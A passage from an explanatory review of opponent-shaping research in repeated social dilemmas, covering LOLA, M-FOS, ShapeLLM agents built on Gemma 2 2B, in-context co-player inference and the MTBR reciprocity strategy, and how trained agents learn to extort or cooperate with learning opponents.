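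A LOLA learner also outscored a naive one, by 0.72 to 0.46. A player did better with LOLA than with naive learning, whichever rule the opponent used. A more elaborate version, which anticipates an opponent's LOLA step, earned 0.83 against a LOLA learner, less than the 0.96 that two ordinary LOLA learners each earned when paired. Foerster and colleagues took this as a sign that LOLA might be hard to exploit, but warned that a method with a wider search might manage to exploit it.

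### Rewarding cooperation, then exploiting it

LOLA looks only one step ahead and assumes that the opponent is naive. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) removed both limits with a method called M-FOS, which treats the opponent's whole course of learning as one longer game. Each step of the longer game is a complete repeated prisoner's dilemma. After each step, the opponent updates its strategy, and a neural network chooses M-FOS's next strategy based on both players' latest ones. Training adjusts the network to raise its total payoff over 100 steps, after which the opponent starts again from a random strategy.

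In the same units, M-FOS averaged 1.49 against a naive learner, which averaged −0.14. LOLA earned only 0.70 against the same kind of opponent. No fixed extortioner could push an unconditional cooperator's payoff below 0, because cooperation would then no longer be worthwhile.

Lu and colleagues show that M-FOS first plays TFT, which makes cooperation profitable and draws the learner towards it. Once the learner cooperates often enough, M-FOS alternates between an extortion-like strategy and defection. While M-FOS defects, the learner loses by cooperating and starts to cooperate less, but only in small steps. M-FOS then returns to extortion, which makes cooperation profitable again, and the learner cooperates more. M-FOS may return to extortion rather than TFT because TFT never defects against a full cooperator, so the cooperator learns nothing from it about forgiving defections. An extortioner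 sometimes defects but still makes forgiveness profitable.

A spell of defection works only if the opponent is slow to respond. Lu and colleagues also trained M-FOS against an opponent that sees M-FOS's next strategy in advance and works out a near-perfect reply. This opponent would defect at once, so a spell of defection would earn nothing. M-FOS settled on a strategy close to ZD extortion, with an average payoff of 1.29, which would correspond to a χ of about 3 if the opponent always cooperated.

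M-FOS had no built-in knowledge of extortion, and *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the researchers were surprised when it learned to extort. Exploitation also depended on the training method. Lu and colleagues used two optimisers and reported the better result for each pairing. With one, M-FOS earned 1.27 against a LOLA learner, which earned −0.09. With the other, the two agents earned 0.97 and 0.98, close to mutual cooperation.

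### Extortion between language models

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, adapted this approach to language models and called the result ShapeLLM. Both players were copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, and chose each move by producing a single token, "C" or "D". The payoffs were as follows, with the row player's listed first.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
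|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Subtracting 1 from each payoff gives the running example, with b = 3 and c = 1.

Training ran in trials of five episodes of 20 rounds each, with five copies of the game running in parallel. The naive learner's prompt described the game and the last round, and its weights changed after every episode. The shaper's prompt also included a count of each outcome so far in the trial, which let it track the learner across episodes. The shaper's weights changed only at the end of a trial, to raise its total payoff over all five episodes.

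| Pair | First player's payoff per round | Second player's payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| Two naive learners | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shaper and naive learner | 3.96 | 0.10 |

These are averages over five runs, from games played after training. The payoffs imply that the shaper cooperated in about 3% of rounds and the naive learner in more than 99%.

A fixed extortioner cannot earn this much. With these payoffs, it can earn at most 3.67, and an unconditional cooperator who faces it always earns more than 1. A shaper can extort more because the learner it faces doesn't reconsider its whole strategy at once. The shaper cut its cooperation sharply early in training, held it at a level that kept the learner cooperating, and then slowly lowered it almost to zero.

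The learner could have earned at least 1 by always defecting, so the final state is far from an equilibrium. It probably stayed there because it had almost stopped trying defection. Each update used 100 rounds, and a player that defects in less than 1% of rounds will often not defect at all in that many. The evaluation tested the pair only as it was at the end of training, so it doesn't show whether the learner would eventually have left this state.

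The shaper also learned much more slowly than its opponent. It updated a fifth as often and had a learning rate a tenth as large, settings that Garcia Segura and colleagues chose to keep training stable. This resembles the case in which a slowly evolving host extorts its fast-evolving symbionts. The researchers didn't test equal learning speeds or pair two shapers.

They did vary the learner's initial chance of cooperating. At about 25%, 50% and 75%, the shaper still earned between 3.95 and 3.99, though learners that started out less cooperative needed a longer period of encouragement first. Giving one naive learner a count of outcomes within each episode, without training it to shape, left both players earning 1.00, so the extra information alone was not enough.

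The outcome of shaping depended on the shaper's payoffs. When Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 and left the learner's payoffs unchanged, every run reached mutual cooperation.

### When both players can shape

When Lu and colleagues trained two M-FOS agents together, the agents averaged 0.99 each, almost the full payoff from mutual cooperation. Most of their final strategies were close to TFT. But this result relied on a training schedule in which each agent first played only naive learners, then met the other M-FOS agent more and more often. Lu and colleagues introduced the schedule because two agents that learn independently from the start tend to be unstable and depend heavily on their starting strategies.

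Two shapers do not always reach a compromise. *COLA* (2022) traces one of LOLA's weaknesses to its assumption that the opponent is naive. A LOLA learner tries to influence its opponent without allowing for the opponent's attempts to influence it. Lu and colleagues found the worst case in the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other. If one goes straight and the other swerves, the first gains 1 and the second loses 1. If neither swerves, both lose 100. LOLA earned 0.94 against a naive learner by going straight until the learner gave way, but two LOLA learners lost an average of 86 each. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who both refuse to give way end up in mutual defection, which harms them much less than a crash does in chicken.

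*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) studied why mutual shaping can nevertheless lead to cooperation. The agents were small recurrent neural networks that played 100-round donation games with b = 2 and c = 1. These networks can learn in context, meaning they adapt to an opponent during a game without changing their weights. The paper separated the process into three stages.

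1. They trained an agent against random memory-one strategies. It learned to work out which kind of opponent it faced and to move to the best reply within a single game.
2. They froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The frozen agent still adapted during each game, and the newcomer learned to extort it.
3. They trained two of these extortioners against each other. Each drew the other towards cooperation within a game, and the weight updates then reinforced the cooperative behaviour.

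The trained extortioners still respond to incentives, so each can make cooperation profitable for the other, whereas two fixed extortioners earn nothing from each other.

The results varied with the training method. Weis and colleagues used advantage actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning method, and one of their own, in which an agent learns to predict the game and simulates 15 rounds ahead before it moves. Mutual cooperation earns each player 1. In the second stage, the actor-critic extortioner earned about 1.25 and the predictive one about 0.9. In the third stage, the predictive agents went on to cooperate. The actor-critic agents also moved towards cooperation, but some runs later collapsed into mutual defection.

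Weis and colleagues then combined the stages. Each agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against random memory-one strategies, with no label identifying the opponent. They compared this with two variants, using ten runs of each.

| Training | Result between learning agents |
|---|---|
| Learners and random strategies, no labels | Cooperation |
| Learners and random strategies, opponents labelled | Mutual defection |
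| Another learner only | Mutual defection |

With labels, an agent can find a good reply without adapting during the game, and an opponent that doesn't adapt can't be shaped. Without the random strategies, the agents have little reason to learn to adapt. Early in the successful runs, learning agents tried to extort each other at the start of a game and cooperated more as it went on. Extortion again led out of defection, as it does in evolving populations, but through mutual influence rather than drift.

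All the learning agents in these experiments updated their weights in the same way, so cooperation did not require one side to learn slowly. But a newcomer may still be able to extort agents that adapt during a game. A direct test of stability would be to freeze the cooperative agents and train a new agent against them, as in the second stage.

### Trained strategies against extortioners in a population

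These experiments study only pairs of players. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained agents and then placed one of the resulting strategies in an evolving population with ZD players.

In training, 49 Q-learners that remembered the last two rounds played 20-round games against each other and against 49 "mentors" with fixed strategies, such as TFT and WSLS. Their reward depended mainly on their own payoff, with a bonus for doing at least as well as the opponent. Although the bonus favoured getting ahead, Su and colleagues selected a form of reciprocity for study, which they call memory-two bilateral reciprocity (MTBR). An MTBR player copies the co-player's last move, except that it cooperates after two successive rounds of mutual defection and forgives a defection in the first round if it cooperated itself.

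This is limited evidence that learners tend towards reciprocity. Su and colleagues set a very low payoff for mutual defection during training to encourage cooperation. The mentors included no extortioners, and some of them never forgave repeated defection, so exploitation was hard to sustain.

They then tested MTBR with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 against the mentor strategies and eight ZD strategies: four extortioners with χ between 2 and 4, two generous strategies and two equalizers. Before any evolution, adding the ZD strategies to the mentor strategies lowered the average payoff from 2.15 to 1.93. When players in a population of 7,000 could imitate those who earned more, the extortioners nearly died out, three forgiving strategies remained, and the average payoff rose to 2.90. When MTBR was available, it took over the population and the average rose to 2.94.

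The payoffs in long matches explain why extortion fails here. The table gives them for MTBR, ALLD and the χ = 3 extortioner that Press and Dyson described, assuming nobody makes mistakes.

| Strategy | Earns from MTBR | MTBR earns from it | Earns from its own kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTBR | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Extortioner, χ = 3 | 2.52 | 1.51 | 1 |
| ALLD | 2.33 | 0.67 | 1 |

The extortioner earns more than an MTBR player when they meet, but less than MTBR players earn from each other, so it cannot invade. A single MTBR player among extortioners earns 1.51 while the extortioners earn 1, so it can invade them. It cannot invade ALLD players, because it wastes one round in three trying to restart cooperation. MTBR players earn more than the defectors only when they make up more than a third of the population.

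Su and colleagues added mutation by letting players sometimes adopt a random strategy from the pool. Even when this happened in 10% of updates, about 77% of the population used MTBR. MTBR remained the most common strategy when players carried out 1% of their moves wrongly, but at a 5% error rate it shared the population with a strategy that forgives 30% of defections.

The pool contained neither ALLC nor ALLD, although cooperation usually breaks down when a population drifts towards ALLC and defectors then invade. An ALLC player ties with MTBR players in a long match without mistakes, so MTBR is not an ESS. Su and colleagues prove the weaker property that, in a large population, selection does not favour any mutant replacing MTBR. In all these tests, the strategies were fixed after training, so no extortioner could adapt to MTBR.

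### Competition between learning rules

Learning rules can also compete within a population, as in McAvoy and colleagues' model of fair and selfish learners. Lu and colleagues' results for pairs give the payoffs for such a contest. Each row shows what a rule earns against the rule in each column, again with b = 2 and c = 1.

| | M-FOS | Naive learner | LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS | 0.99 | 1.49 | 1.27 |
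| Naive learner | −0.14 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| LOLA | −0.09 | 0.70 | 0.91 |

M-FOS earns more than the other two rules against every opponent, including itself, so it would spread from any starting mixture and is an ESS of this three-rule game. But the extortion ends when M-FOS takes over, because M-FOS players cooperate with each other, as tagged extortioners do.

The calculation also assumes that M-FOS players can tell which kind of opponent they face, because Lu and colleagues trained a separate M-FOS network for each pairing. The advantage over LOLA also depends on the optimiser. With the optimiser that did not produce a strategy for exploiting LOLA, a LOLA learner earns 0.98 against M-FOS, barely less than the 0.99 that M-FOS players earn against each other.

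The table leaves out players who never learn, and including them could change the result. A fixed extortioner with χ = 2 could earn 1.2 against either an M-FOS player or a selfish learner, because the best reply to it is to cooperate fully. Such extortioners would spread until they made up about a quarter of the population. If shapers do learn to give in to opponents who cannot change, fixed extortion could persist among them as a minority strategy.

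A simulation would have to check this, and the largest one so far uses simpler games. In *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning*, Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame (2024) simulated 200,000 naive or LOLA learners, who all learned at the same rate and met a random partner at every step. LOLA learners promoted cooperation in the stag hunt, where two hunters have to cooperate to catch large prey, but delayed it in the hawk–dove game, which resembles chicken. Players met for only one round at a time, so they could not reciprocate, and Bouteiller and colleagues left the repeated prisoner's dilemma to later work.

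Random partners would also weaken the incentive to shape a learner. M-FOS and ShapeLLM first encourage a learner to cooperate and then benefit from that same learner. In a large population where partners keep changing, the shaper would give up payoff to encourage cooperation, but most of the benefit would go to whoever met that learner next. Extortion through shaping therefore probably needs lasting partnerships, just as extortionate hosts need symbionts of their own.
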